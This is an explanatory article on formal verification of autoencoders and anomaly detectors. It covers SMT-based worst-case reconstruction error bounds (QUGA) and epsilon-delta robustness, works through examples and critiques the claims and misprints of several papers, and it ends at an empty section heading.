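# Formal verification of unsupervised neural networks

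## How neural network verification works and what it takes from the label

Formal verification of a neural network tries to prove mathematically that the network behaves in a stated way on every input in some region, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. The field grew up around image classifiers after Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2014 that a tiny, carefully chosen change to an image can make a trained classifier put it in a different class. Böing (2023), in *Verification of Unsupervised Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis at TU Dortmund, describes the years since then as an arms race in which every new defence met a new attack. A proof offers a way out of that race, at least for the inputs it covers, because it shows that there is no bad input among them for an attacker to find.

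Nearly all of this work concerns supervised networks, which learn from examples labeled with the right answer. Many useful networks learn without labels. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its own input, and an anomaly detector learns what ordinary data look like so that it can flag data that differ. As Böing argues, there is no reason to think such networks are immune to the instability that Szegedy found. But the property "the class must not change" has no meaning for a network without classes, so someone has to define a different property before there is anything to prove. The right choice of property is less obvious than it might seem.

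### The three parts of a verification problem

A verification problem consists of a network, a region of inputs and a property that must hold for every input in the region. The network is already trained, so it is a fixed function with known weights. The region is most often a box around a reference input x₀. It contains every input whose L-infinity distance from x₀, meaning the largest difference in any single coordinate, is at most some number ε. For an image, this means each pixel can independently get lighter or darker by up to ε.

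The property is a condition on the output. It might be that a collision-avoidance system for aircraft gives correct steering commands. For a classifier the usual choice is class-change robustness: no input within distance ε of x₀ receives a different class. Write s(c, x) for the score that the network gives class c on input x, and y for the class with the highest score at x₀. The property is then:

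> for every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε and every class c ≠ y: s(y, x) > s(c, x)

Even a small box contains too many inputs to test one by one. The first autoencoders that Böing verified take 35 numbers as input, and a box in 35 dimensions has 2³⁵ corners, about 34 billion. Testing every corner would still miss the interior, where the worst input may be.

A network small enough to check by hand shows how a verifier gets around this. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden neurons with the ReLU activation function, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero.

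- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- score of class A = h₁
- score of class B = h₂ + 1

At the reference input (1, 1), the hidden values are 2 and 0, so class A scores 2 and class B scores 1. How far can the two inputs move before the scores are equal?

### Bound propagation and SMT solving

Bound propagation is the fast method. It computes guaranteed limits on each layer's values from the limits on the layer before. Let ε be 0.2, so that both inputs lie between 0.8 and 1.2. Their sum lies between 1.6 and 2.4 and their difference between −0.4 and 0.4, so h₁ lies between 1.6 and 2.4 and h₂ between 0 and 0.4. Class A therefore scores at least 1.6 and class B at most 1.4. A handful of additions thus proves that class A scores higher for all of the infinitely many inputs in the box.

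Now let ε be 0.3. The same arithmetic gives class A at least 1.4 and class B at most 1.6, so the method is inconclusive, even though the property holds. Class A drops to 1.4 only when both inputs are 0.7, and class B rises to 1.6 only when x₁ is 1.3 and x₂ is 0.7. No single input does both, but simple bounds on each neuron don't capture that. Much of the research on approximate methods is about better ways to represent how neurons depend on one another.

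An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over arithmetic constraints can be satisfied, avoids the problem by searching for a counterexample. One writes down a formula that describes the network, adds the limits of the box, and adds the opposite of the property, here that class B scores at least as high as class A. A ReLU neuron with incoming sum v and output h becomes

> (v < 0 and h = 0) or (v ≥ 0 and h = v)

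The solver picks one side of each "or". This leaves a set of linear inequalities, and standard methods can determine whether any input satisfies them all. Any such input is a counterexample. If there is none, the solver tries another combination.

In the example with ε = 0.3, x₁ + x₂ is never below 1.4, so the first neuron is always on and only the second needs a case split.

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, class A leads by (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 1 = 2x₂ − 1, which is at least 0.4.
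- If x₁ < x₂, then h₂ is zero and class A leads by x₁ + x₂ − 1, again at least 0.4.

Class B's score never reaches class A's, so the property holds. With ε = 0.6, the box includes the input (0.4, 0.4), where class A scores 0.8 and class B scores 1. The solver would return an input like this as a counterexample. The exact limit for this network is ε = 0.5, where the two scores first tie.

Both methods are sound, meaning that they never report a false property as proved. Only the SMT solver is also complete, meaning that, given enough time, it either proves the property or returns a counterexample. That time can be very long, because a network with k ReLU neurons has up to 2ᵏ combinations of neurons switched on and off, which for 100 neurons is about 10³⁰. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the general problem is NP-complete, so a method that is fast on every network is unlikely. Bound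 propagation scales much better, and it also handles smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, which the exact methods that Böing surveys cannot. However, it can return "unknown", which leaves the user with neither a proof nor a counterexample.

The definition of soundness assumes exact arithmetic, but solvers round their calculations. Böing attributed some of his failed runs, on networks whose weights had become very small, to numerical imprecision in the solver.

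### What the label contributes

None of the methods above needs a labelled dataset, because the verifier takes the class y from the network's own output at x₀. The property still depends indirectly on the label in three ways.

Böing describes the reference input x₀ as having a "presumably correct label", y. If the network is wrong at x₀, a proof of class-change robustness proves that it is wrong throughout the box. People accept the property as a safety property because they have picked a reference input whose class they know.

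The label also defines a violation: the property fails exactly when some other class scores at least as high as y. This condition compares two outputs, so it enters the solver's formula as a linear inequality.

Because classes are discrete, nobody has to choose a tolerance for the output. In the example with ε = 0.3, the score of class A ranges from 1.4 to 2.6 across the box. This variation does not matter, because the output becomes unacceptable only where another class's score ties with A's, and training has already determined where that happens. Someone still has to choose ε, but ε describes the disturbance expected at the input, not how much the output may change.

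This last benefit comes from having classes, not from supervision itself. A supervised network that predicts a price has a correct answer for each training example, but its predictions will nearly always have some error, and a person has to decide how much is too much. Unsupervised networks have the same difficulty, and they usually also lack correct answers to compare their outputs with.

### What autoencoders and anomaly detectors lack

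An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns the input into a latent code, and a decoder, which produces an approximation of the input from that code. The latent code is a shorter list of numbers in a smaller internal layer. In Böing's first experiments, the encoder reduced 35 numbers to 5. The distance between an input and the autoencoder's output for it is called the reconstruction error. Training uses the same procedure as for a classifier, except that the target for each input is the input itself and the quantity to minimise is the square of the reconstruction error.

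The input is the training target, but it cannot replace the label by itself. The latent code is too small to hold everything in the input, so the output differs from the input almost everywhere, and a test that required them to be equal would count nearly every input as a violation. The test needs a tolerance, and nothing in the network or its training provides one.

Pal and Johnson (2022), in *Safety and Robustness Verification of Autoencoder-Based Regression Models using the NNV Tool*, give an example of how the result depends on the tolerance. Their autoencoder cleans up a sensor signal of 100 time steps before passing it to a controller, and they computed limits on its output when the sensor adds a spike to the signal. The output limits passed at every time step with a tolerance of 0.0389 around the undisturbed signal, but the same limits failed at 5 of the 100 steps when the tolerance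 was 0.0233. In their setting, the controller's permitted input range can determine which tolerance to use, but many autoencoders don't feed a system with such a clearly defined range.

An anomaly detector gives each input an anomaly score, which is higher for inputs it treats as more unusual, and reports an anomaly when the score exceeds a threshold. An autoencoder can serve as a detector with its reconstruction error as the score, on the assumption that it reconstructs familiar inputs better than unusual ones. A one-class detector has no decoder. Deep SVDD, for example, trains a network to map normal data close to one fixed point and uses the distance from that point as the score.

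Without a threshold, a one-class detector, like an autoencoder, lacks a violation test and a tolerance. A threshold provides both, because it turns the detector into a classifier with two classes, normal and anomalous. The threshold substitutes for a class boundary, but a person has to set it, so a proof about the detector also depends on that choice. Böing set it so that 80% of the training points scored at or below it, which means that his detectors classified up to a fifth of their own training data as anomalous.

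The threshold cannot supply the presumed correct answer. Without a label, someone has to assume that x₀ is normal, perhaps because it comes from the training data or because an expert has looked at it. The assumption also determines which mistake one is trying to rule out. Near a normal input, the mistake is a false alarm, where the detector reports a normal input as an anomaly. Near an anomalous input, it is a missed anomaly. Inputs that can be assumed anomalous are harder to find, since a one-class detector typically learns from normal data and its training set contains few anomalies.

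### Why no standard definition followed

The training loss is a written statement of what the network should do, but *Quality Guarantees for Autoencoders via Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks* (Böing, Roy and colleagues, 2020) explains why it is not enough to define the property to verify. The loss adds up errors over a finite set of training inputs. If 999 of 1,000 inputs have a squared error of 0.01 and the last has a squared error of 5, the average is still low, at just under 0.015, although one input's error is 500 times that of the others. Inputs outside the training set do not affect the average at all. A good test score has the same limits, because it also covers only a finite set of inputs. The error may be unbounded over the whole input space, so any guarantee has to name a region, and the loss does not specify which one.

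The other obstacle is that people use autoencoders for quite different jobs.

For compression, the reconstruction error should stay low across a wide region. For anomaly detection, low error would be a problem if the region contains anomalies, because the detector relies on reconstructing anomalies badly. For a denoiser, the useful guarantee is that noisy versions of a signal all produce outputs close to the clean signal. Low reconstruction error isn't enough, since a network that copies its input perfectly has no reconstruction error but removes no noise. If a later program uses the latent codes, the most important property may be that the codes for two groups of inputs never mix.

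Böing and colleagues nevertheless built on reconstruction because "all autoencoders share the goal of reconstructing the input". This is mostly right as a description of training, although some denoising autoencoders learn to rebuild a clean input from a noisy copy. Building on reconstruction gives a definition that applies to any autoencoder, and it is useful to know the worst-case reconstruction error, which is the largest reconstruction error over all inputs in a region. The shared goal is less convincing as a claim about what users need, since someone who runs a denoiser could receive a valid proof about a property that doesn't matter to them. Böing seems to have noticed this problem, because his later work adds epsilon-delta robustness, the property that inputs within ε of a reference input give outputs within δ of the reference output, and he demonstrates it on denoising.

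### Three claims on the same ground

With no agreed property, the early literature is scattered, and its authors seem not to have known of one another's work on the problem.

*Verification of deep probabilistic models* (Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues, 2018), from DeepMind, is the earliest work discussed here. It lists the variational autoencoder (VAE), an autoencoder whose encoder gives a probability distribution over latent codes, among the models its framework covers. Random latent codes can take extreme values, so a strict worst-case guarantee would be trivial or meaningless. The framework instead requires the decoder's output to satisfy a linear constraint with high probability for every conditioning input in a set. The experiments used a different model, the neural process, which predicts whole functions from a few known points. The paper did not bound any reconstruction error.

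In 2020 Böing and colleagues announced "the first framework to bound the worst-case error of an autoencoder" in a region. Two years later Pal and Johnson presented what they called "the first formal verification approach for autoencoders" and wrote that they knew of no earlier verification work on such networks. In his 2023 thesis Böing described the 2020 paper as "the only other work on unsupervised neural network verification".

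The 2020 claim is narrow enough to be consistent with the DeepMind paper, which addresses a different property. The 2020 paper alone disproves Pal and Johnson's broad claim. Their abstract makes a more careful claim, that theirs is the first reachability analysis of an autoencoder (computing, layer by layer, a set that contains every possible output), and neither earlier paper contradicts it. Böing's 2023 remark overlooks the work of both other groups.

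The reference lists fit this picture. Pal and Johnson cite fifty works, including a later paper by Dvijotham and a paper on recurrent networks co-written by Daniel Neider and Rajarshi Roy, two of Böing's co-authors. They cite neither the 2020 autoencoder paper nor the 2018 paper. Böing's thesis cites earlier reachability work that Johnson co-wrote, but not the autoencoder paper or anything by Dvijotham and colleagues. The related-work section of the 2020 paper does not mention VAEs. So these groups read some of each other's work, but not the parts that overlapped most, probably because they used different terms. One group wrote about "unsupervised adversarial examples", another about "autoencoder-based regression models" and the third about "deep probabilistic models", and a search for any of these phrases could easily miss the other two.

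The properties differ in what serves as the reference, what counts as a violation, and how much the user must choose. The table compares them with class-change robustness, where ε is the only number the user sets.

| Property | Reference | Violation | Left to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-change robustness | The class at x₀, presumed correct | Another class scores at least as high | ε |
| Worst-case reconstruction error below a limit | Each input itself | Reconstruction error above the limit | Region, limit |
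| Epsilon-delta robustness | The network's output at x₀ | An output more than δ away | ε, δ |
| Output close to a clean signal | The undisturbed signal | An output outside the tolerance | Size of the fault, tolerance |
| No false alarm near a normal input | x₀, presumed normal | Anomaly score above the threshold | ε, threshold |
| No missed anomaly in a region | The whole region, presumed anomalous | Anomaly score at or below the threshold | Region, threshold |
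| Probabilistic output constraint | A stated linear constraint | The constraint fails too often over random latent codes | Input set, constraint, permitted failure probability |

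## Bounding the worst reconstruction error in a region

In 2020, Böing and colleagues built QUGA (Quality Guarantees for Autoencoders), a method based on the reconstruction error. The user picks a region of inputs and an accuracy, and QUGA computes the largest reconstruction error in that region to within the chosen accuracy.

### Adversarial examples without a label

Researchers call the slightly altered inputs that fool a classifier adversarial examples. Böing and colleagues define an unsupervised adversarial example as any input x for which the autoencoder f has a reconstruction error above a chosen limit t:

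> dist(x, f(x)) > t

(The paper writes ε for this limit, but in class-change robustness ε is a distance between inputs.)

The definition of an unsupervised adversarial example includes no reference input, so the example need not resemble anything the network reconstructs well. It might be noise that no sensor would produce, in which case a large error does no harm. The definition is useful only after someone has chosen a region where the error should be small.

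The worst-case reconstruction error over a region A is then

> wce(f, A) = sup { dist(x, f(x)) : x in A }

The supremum, "sup", is the smallest number that no error in A exceeds. If the region is bounded and includes its boundary, then because f is continuous, some input attains that number and the supremum is a maximum.

The reconstruction error of the networks in QUGA's experiments has no maximum over the whole input space. Their encoder turns 35 numbers into 5 with a single layer of weights, so the input can move in at least 30 independent directions without changing the latent code. The output stays the same as the input moves in these directions, so the error can grow without limit.

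### The three parts of the formula

SMT solvers handle linear constraints well, so QUGA accepts only problems that reduce to linear constraints. Every neuron must be linear or a ReLU, though Böing notes that convolutional and pooling layers would also work. The distance must be L-infinity or L1 (the sum of the absolute differences over all coordinates), since the Euclidean distance involves squares. The region must be a finite union of convex polytopes (flat-faced bodies such as boxes). Training still minimises the squared Euclidean error, so the proof concerns a somewhat different quantity.

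Within these restrictions, QUGA joins three formulas with "and":

- The network: one equation for each neuron, with the usual "or" for each ReLU.
- The region: one linear inequality for each face of a polytope, with an "or" between polytopes if there are several.
- An error above t: in at least one coordinate i, either xᵢ − f(x)ᵢ > t or f(x)ᵢ − xᵢ > t.

A solution to the formula assigns a value to every neuron, including the inputs, so its input values give an unsupervised adversarial example. Conversely, running the network on any such example produces neuron values that solve the formula. Therefore, if the solver finds that the formula has no solution, the error is at most t everywhere in the region.

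The formula differs from the classifier's only in its last part, which has two alternatives for each coordinate instead of one for each competing class. With 35 coordinates, there are 70 alternatives. The 5 ReLU neurons in QUGA's experiments have at most 32 on-off combinations, so the solver has to check at most 32 × 70 = 2,240 sets of linear inequalities for a single box.

### A network with a worst error of exactly 3

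The paper illustrates the formula on an autoencoder with two inputs, one hidden neuron and two outputs:

> h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), output = (2h, −2h), with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1

The last equation in the printed formula, "x3,2 = (−2)x3,2", has a misprint. The right-hand side should contain the hidden value, x2,1, instead of the second output, x3,2. As printed, the equation forces the second output to be zero. Böing repeats the error in his thesis with different indices.

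With the correct equation, finding the worst error takes only a few lines. If x₁ ≤ x₂, the hidden value and both outputs are zero, so the error is the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, which is at most 1.

If x₁ > x₂, the hidden value is x₁ − x₂, and the differences between input and output are

- first coordinate: x₁ − 2(x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂ − x₁
- second coordinate: x₂ + 2(x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ − x₂

Neither coordinate's reconstruction error can exceed 3 in absolute value while both inputs stay between −1 and 1. Both errors reach 3 in absolute value at the input (1, −1), where the network outputs (4, −4). The worst-case reconstruction error over the box is therefore exactly 3.

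The error in the first coordinate alone reaches 3, so the misprinted formula happens to give the same worst error. But it gives wrong errors elsewhere. At (1, 0), the real network outputs (2, −2), an error of 2, while the misprinted one would output (2, 0), an error of 1.

The worst input here is a corner of the box, and in Böing's experiments the worst inputs were also usually at corners. The region divides into flat-sided pieces within which no neuron switches on or off. Within each piece, the difference between input and output in each coordinate is a linear function plus a constant, so its absolute value is largest at one of the piece's corners. There is therefore always a worst input either at a corner of the region or at a point where some neuron is about to switch. Böing attributed his result to the training data, reasoning that the network learned on inputs inside the region, so the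 error should grow towards the edge. That may also contribute.

### Searching for the limit

For each limit t, the SMT solver returns only yes or no, so QUGA calls it repeatedly. Starting from a guess, QUGA doubles t as long as the solver finds a counterexample, or halves it as long as there is none, until it has a lower end that some input's reconstruction error exceeds and an upper end that no input's error exceeds. It then repeatedly tests the midpoint and replaces one end with it. It stops when the interval is narrower than twice the chosen accuracy, and returns the midpoint.

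On the small network, with a starting guess of 2 and an accuracy of 0.1, the search runs as follows.

| Limit t | Does some input exceed it? | Worst error lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 2 and an unknown upper end |
| 4 | No | 2 and 4 |
| 3 | No | 2 and 3 |
| 2.5 | Yes | 2.5 and 3 |
| 2.75 | Yes | 2.75 and 3 |
| 2.875 | Yes | 2.875 and 3 |

The interval is now 0.125 wide, so QUGA returns its midpoint, 2.9375. This is within 0.1 of the true value, as the paper's theorem guarantees. But it is not a proven limit, because the error at the input (1, −1) is larger. The solver has proved that the error is at most 3, the upper end of the interval. A user who has only the midpoint can add the accuracy to it to get a safe but slightly loose limit.

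Halving the permitted inaccuracy requires only about one more solver call, but each call takes a lot of computation.

### How low the worst error can go

A limit of 3 sounds bad for inputs between −1 and 1, but zero is not achievable. Kvalheim and Sontag (2025) proved in *Autoencoding Dynamics* that when the latent code has fewer dimensions than the data, no continuous encoder and decoder can reduce the worst error below a certain positive value.

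Their proof uses the Borsuk–Ulam theorem. Under this theorem, if each point on a sphere's surface is continuously assigned a list of numbers, with no more numbers than the surface has dimensions, then some two opposite points get the same list. Here the list is the latent code, so two opposite points share a code and the decoder produces the same output for both. The distance from that output to at least one of the points is therefore at least half the distance between them.

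The theorem covers curved data sets in general and gives no bound for a box, but the same argument yields one. The surface of a box with equal sides is a deformed sphere whose opposite points are one side length apart in L-infinity distance, so the worst error over the box is at least half the side length. For the small network's box, this lower bound is 1, so the network's worst error is three times that of the best possible autoencoder.

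A network that ignores its input and always outputs the centre of the box reaches this floor, because its error is never more than half the side length. If the box consists of a clean signal plus noise, this network is also a perfect denoiser, and its entire reconstruction error is noise that it correctly removed. A worst-case reconstruction error near half the side length is therefore the best achievable, and part of any larger error may also be noise removal. Pal and Johnson avoided this problem by comparing the output with the undisturbed signal instead of the input.

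The same kind of reasoning shows that the average error can be far smaller than the worst error. Suppose the data lie on a circle of radius 1 and the latent code is a single number. By Borsuk–Ulam, two opposite points share a code, so at least one of them has an error of 1 or more. Yet *Why should autoencoders work?* (Kvalheim and Sontag, 2023) shows that the mean squared error can be made arbitrarily small. The encoder can unroll all but a short arc of the circle onto a line segment. Over that arc, the code has to run back from one end of the segment to the other, and the decoder turns those codes into points all around the circle. Shortening the arc reduces the average error, but the worst error remains at least 1. A random test set would rarely contain a point from the arc, but a complete verifier would find a point with a large error if the region included the arc.

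### The sine and heartbeat experiments

Böing and colleagues used 35-5-35 autoencoders with ReLU codes and linear outputs in experiments on two datasets. The first consisted of artificial sine waves with either 35 or 105 time steps per cycle and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 at every step. Cutting them into 35-step windows gives four patterns: the whole short wave and the beginning, middle and end of the long one. The second, ECG5000, is a collection of heartbeat recordings. They took its two main classes, cut each 140-step recording into four windows, and used the class averages as prototypes. KDD-OpenSource's *QUGA* repository contains the proofs and the code for both experiments.

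For the heartbeats, each region is the prototype with a margin of 0.25. For the sine waves, it is a box around the curve with "width 0.2 in every dimension", which the paper says contains the majority of the training data. This is true of single time steps, but the network's input is a window of 35 steps, and most training windows leave the box at one or more steps, so the guarantee does not cover them. If the box extends 0.2 to each side of the curve, the noise stays within it about 95% of the time at each step, but at all 35 steps in only about a fifth of the windows. If 0.2 is the full width, almost no window lies entirely inside.

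For comparison, Böing and colleagues sampled points from each region and recorded the largest error they found. They set QUGA's accuracy to 0.025.

| Region | QUGA | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Short sine wave | 0.297 | 0.211 |
| Long sine wave, beginning | 0.422 | 0.255 |
| Long sine wave, middle | 0.297 | 0.214 |
| Long sine wave, end | 0.266 | 0.189 |
| Heartbeat class 1, window 1 | 1.359 | 1.189 |
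| Heartbeat class 1, window 2 | 1.016 | 0.829 |
| Heartbeat class 1, window 3 | 0.828 | 0.651 |
| Heartbeat class 1, window 4 | 1.078 | 0.908 |
| Heartbeat class 2, window 1 | 1.453 | 1.255 |
| Heartbeat class 2, window 2 | 0.766 | 0.563 |
| Heartbeat class 2, window 3 | 0.766 | 0.546 |
| Heartbeat class 2, window 4 | 0.953 | 0.774 |

The values in the QUGA column seem to be midpoints of intervals 1/32 wide, since each is an odd multiple of 1/64, rounded to three decimals. If so, the proven limit for the beginning of the long wave is 0.4375, not 0.422. The difference is small, but it matters to anyone using the number as a guarantee.

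The largest errors found by sampling were between 60% and 87% of QUGA's values. Sampling did worst at the beginning of the long wave, where the autoencoder also did worst and its output on the counterexample was visibly less smooth than on the other three. Sampling put the error there at 0.255, little more than in the other regions, so a tester who relied on it would have largely missed how much worse the autoencoder did there.

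Sampling falls short because the worst inputs are at corners of the box, where all 35 coordinates are at their extremes and their effects on some output add up. Most of these effects cancel at a random point. For example, the sum of 35 numbers between −1 and 1 can be as high as 35, but its standard deviation for uniform random draws is only about 3.4, and even a million draws would seldom produce a sum above 17. More time hardly helped for the same reason, and the sampling estimates are almost flat in the paper's plot of error against runtime, which extends to 4,500 seconds.

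However, random sampling is a weak baseline. A search that follows the slope of the reconstruction error upwards would reach a corner much faster. Böing later used attacks of this kind, and *ALMA* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and Ntoutsi, 2025) presents one designed specifically for autoencoders, although it looks for the small disturbances that damage the output most. The comparison therefore shows that QUGA beats blind sampling, but not how far it would beat a good attack at finding bad inputs, though no attack can provide an upper limit on the error.

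The runtimes, too, reflect the choice of tool more than the difficulty of the problem. QUGA used Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver with no special treatment for neural networks, and Böing and colleagues concede that it was too slow for standard image datasets such as MNIST. For a network with 5 ReLU neurons, the search is unnecessary. In each of the 32 on-off combinations of these neurons, the error in each coordinate is linear, so a linear program (which maximises a linear function under linear constraints) finds its exact maximum. Solving at most 2,240 such programs, each with 35 unknowns, would give the exact worst error, and an ordinary solver needs well under a second for each. This approach becomes impractical as the number of ReLU neurons grows, but at this size it would have been a more informative comparison than sampling.

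The heartbeat results look worse than the sine results even relative to the size of the region. With a margin of 0.25, the worst error is at least 0.25, but QUGA's values are roughly three to six times that, so noise removal cannot account for most of the error.

Training can reduce the worst error. In follow-up work that Böing summarises, the training procedure generated altered inputs with high reconstruction errors and trained the autoencoder on them. One version trained it to reproduce the altered input, and the other to recover the original. He reports that worst-case errors fell substantially on all datasets and that errors in general became smaller. For VAEs, *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) includes a bound on the worst-case error in the training objective.

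### Do separate outputs prove separate codes?

Böing and colleagues also used the heartbeat data to show that QUGA can prove that the latent codes of two input regions never overlap. For each region, they plotted a corridor containing every possible output at each time step. Because the corridors of the two classes separate in the last window, they concluded that the network keeps the latent codes of the two regions separate there.

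The inference is valid. If an input from one region and an input from the other had the same code, the decoder would turn that code into a single output, which would have to lie in both corridors at every time step. This is impossible if there is a time step at which the corridors don't overlap. In *Introducing Quality Guarantees for Autoencoders*, a short 2021 version of the work, Böing, Roy and colleagues point to step 137 as one such step.

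The converse fails, because a decoder can map different codes to the same output. Suppose every input from one region receives the code (1, 0), every input from the other receives (1, 5), and the decoder uses only the first number. The two regions' codes never overlap, but their outputs are identical. In QUGA's experiments the decoder is linear apart from constants, so this could happen only if some change in the five code values had no effect on any of the 35 outputs. That would be unusual in a trained network, but one would have to check.

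Overlapping corridors are even weaker evidence that codes mix. A corridor records the range at each time step separately and loses the connection between steps. For example, with only two time steps, one region's outputs might lie on the line from (0, 0) to (2, 2) and the other's on the line from (1, 0) to (3, 2). The ranges overlap at both steps, but the lines are parallel and have no point in common. The corridors overlap in the first three windows of the heartbeat data. Böing and colleagues are right that they cannot guarantee separation there, but their claim that both clusters "mix-up" doesn't follow from the overlap.

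The worst-case errors help show how much of the success in the fourth window is due to the autoencoder. Two inputs with the same code have the same output, so the distance between them is at most the sum of their reconstruction errors. Any two inputs further apart than that must have different codes. The upper ends of the intervals for the two classes add up to about 2.84 in the first window, 1.81 in the second, 1.63 in the third and 2.06 in the fourth. By this measure, the network does better in the second and third windows, where the proof failed, than in the fourth, where it succeeded. The proof probably succeeded there because the two classes of heartbeat differ more towards the end of the recording, so even a fairly inaccurate autoencoder keeps them apart.

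The latent space can be checked directly, without knowing where the encoder places the two regions. The paper uses the outputs instead, arguing that a direct check was impossible without control over that placement. One can write two copies of the encoder into a single formula, restrict the input of one copy to the first region and of the other to the second, and require all five codes to be equal across the two copies. QUGA already uses constraints of this kind, and the formula has 10 ReLU neurons in total. If it has a solution, the solver returns a pair of inputs, one from each region, with the same codes. If it has none, no such pair exists. This check would also have settled the first three windows.

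The direct formula has another advantage if the codes will be used to train a classifier, as Böing and colleagues suggest. Codes that never coincide can still be so close that rounding or a little noise could cause one to be mistaken for another. Replacing "equal" with "within a distance g of each other in every coordinate" turns the formula into a test for a gap of size g. The corridors also give a lower bound on the gap. If they are a distance d apart at some time step, the codes must differ in at least one coordinate by at least d divided by the sum of the absolute weights that lead to that output.

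## Bounding how far the output moves when the input is perturbed

Epsilon-delta robustness, the second property Böing defined, compares each output with the output at one fixed reference input. A low worst-case reconstruction error does not prove denoising, because an accurate reconstruction moves whenever the input does.

### The largest disturbance for a given tolerance

An autoencoder f is epsilon-delta robust at x₀ if

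> for every x with dist(x, x₀) < ε: dist(f(x), f(x₀)) < δ

Here ε is the size of the disturbance at the input and δ is the movement that the user will accept at the output. The condition has the same form as the textbook definition of continuity. Continuity only requires that some positive ε exists for each δ, and for a network of linear and ReLU neurons one always does. What matters in practice is how large ε can be, so Böing also defines a measure, the largest ε for which the property holds at a fixed δ:

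> rob(δ) = sup { ε > 0 : f is epsilon-delta robust at x₀ }

His thesis illustrates the property on a network with two inputs and one hidden neuron:

> h = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂), output = (h, 0)

(The drawing of this network labels the first weight −2. The output at the reference input (0.5, 0) would then be (0, 0), but the thesis gives it as (1, 0), so the +2 in the formula must be right.)

If each input moves by at most ε, the sum inside the ReLU changes by at most 2ε + 0.5ε = 2.5ε. The ReLU never enlarges a change, so the output also moves by at most 2.5ε. It moves by exactly that much when x₁ rises by ε and x₂ falls by ε. With δ = 0.2, the largest ε is 0.2 / 2.5 = 0.08. Böing's example uses ε = 0.1, which is too large because the first output at (0.6, −0.1) is 1.25 instead of 1.

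For larger networks, an SMT solver does this. The formula has the same structure as QUGA's, except that a violation means that some output coordinate differs from its value at x₀ by at least δ. If the property holds for one ε, it holds for every smaller one, so a binary search over ε finds the measure to any chosen accuracy. One could also fix ε and search for the smallest δ, which would suit a user who knows how noisy the sensor is but has no firm tolerance for the output.

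### How stability relates to reconstruction error

If a network copies its input, its output moves exactly as far as the input, so its largest ε equals δ. A network that gives the same output for every input is useless, yet it passes the test for any ε and δ. Böing therefore warns against judging an autoencoder by its robustness alone.

The copying network is a useful baseline. A network whose largest ε is greater than δ shrinks every disturbance whose size lies between δ and ε. If its largest ε is smaller than δ, it enlarges at least one disturbance near the edge of the box.

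The triangle inequality links the two properties. Going from x to f(x) by way of x₀ and f(x₀) gives

> dist(x, f(x)) ≤ dist(x, x₀) + dist(x₀, f(x₀)) + dist(f(x₀), f(x)) < ε + r₀ + δ

where r₀ is the reconstruction error at the reference input. Finding r₀ takes a single run of the network, so anyone with a robustness proof gets a limit on the worst-case reconstruction error almost for free. In the small network r₀ is 0.5, and with ε = 0.08 and δ = 0.2 the limit is 0.78. The true worst error in that box is 0.62. The limit is loose because it allows for the input and the output moving in opposite directions, whereas here the output rises when x₁ does.

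The reverse argument is less useful. If the reconstruction error never exceeds w in the box, the same inequality shows that the output moves by at most w + ε + r₀. This bound is never less than ε, so it cannot prove that a network shrinks disturbances.

### The denoising proof on a sine curve

Böing's main demonstration proves that an autoencoder removes noise. He trained a denoising autoencoder on noisy copies of a single sine curve with 30 time steps, took the clean curve as x₀ and set δ to 0.1. The largest ε was 0.288, so if a signal stays within 0.288 of the clean curve at every time step, the network's output stays within 0.1 of its output for the clean curve.

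The thesis states a slightly different conclusion, that the outputs lie within 0.1 of the clean curve itself. This would follow only if the network reproduced the clean curve exactly. A network that always outputs the sine curve raised by 1 is epsilon-delta robust for every ε and δ, yet each of its outputs is wrong by 1. A claim about denoising should still measure distance from the clean curve, because a denoising network learns from corrupted inputs paired with clean targets, as *A Geometric Understanding of Denoising Autoencoder with Applications to Image Denoising* (2026) explains.

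Böing does not report r₀, the distance between the clean curve and the network's output for it. The proof implies that every output lies within 0.1 + r₀ of the clean curve. If r₀ is below 0.188, this bound is less than 0.288, so the network brings the noisiest signals closer to the curve. The training makes a small r₀ likely. Alternatively, replacing f(x₀) with the clean curve in the formula would change only some constants and let the solver prove or refute the intended claim directly.

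Böing also notes that the proof does not show that noise shrinks for signals within 0.1 of the curve. A deviation of 0.02 could grow to 0.09 without violating the property. Repeating the search with a smaller δ would cover smaller deviations, but no finite number of repetitions would reach zero. A simpler check works for the smallest deviations, because close to x₀ the network is normally a single linear function plus a constant. If the absolute values of that function's weights add up to less than 1 for each output, the network shrinks every small disturbance.

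### Why the test failed on real data

Böing then ran the test on five public time-series datasets, including robot sensor readings and heartbeats. The autoencoders had between 65 and 84 inputs, a latent code of 5 numbers and a layer of 25 neurons on each side of it. Each dataset has two classes, and he used the class averages as reference inputs. He noted that a clustering algorithm could have supplied such points without labels. He again set δ to 0.1.

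The largest ε stayed below 0.1 on every dataset, even for networks trained with Böing's method for making verification faster, which tolerated disturbances about twice as large as the others did. Böing writes that he "did not prove denoising for any dataset", which understates the result because his solver is complete. A largest ε below δ therefore means that the network amplifies some disturbance near the class average.

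It doesn't follow that these autoencoders fail to remove ordinary noise. Suppose the clean data lie on the line through (0, 0) and (2, 1), and a linear autoencoder works as follows:

> code = 0.4x₁ + 0.2x₂, output = (2 × code, code)

The denoiser reproduces every point on the line exactly and removes any disturbance perpendicular to it. Independent random noise with standard deviation 0.1 in each input produces output noise with standard deviations of about 0.09 and 0.045. But when both inputs rise by ε, the first output rises by 0.8ε + 0.4ε = 1.2ε. For δ = 0.1, the largest allowable ε is therefore 0.083, so this sensible denoiser fails the test.

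A worst-case disturbance can look just like the difference between two clean signals, and no network can remove such a disturbance without also erasing the difference. The sine data contain only one clean signal, so the network could safely pull everything towards it. A class of real heartbeats contains many normal signals, and an autoencoder that passed the test around the class average would have to erase some of the differences between them. The failures on real data are therefore at least partly what one would expect from a good autoencoder.

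### Networks trained alike can differ widely

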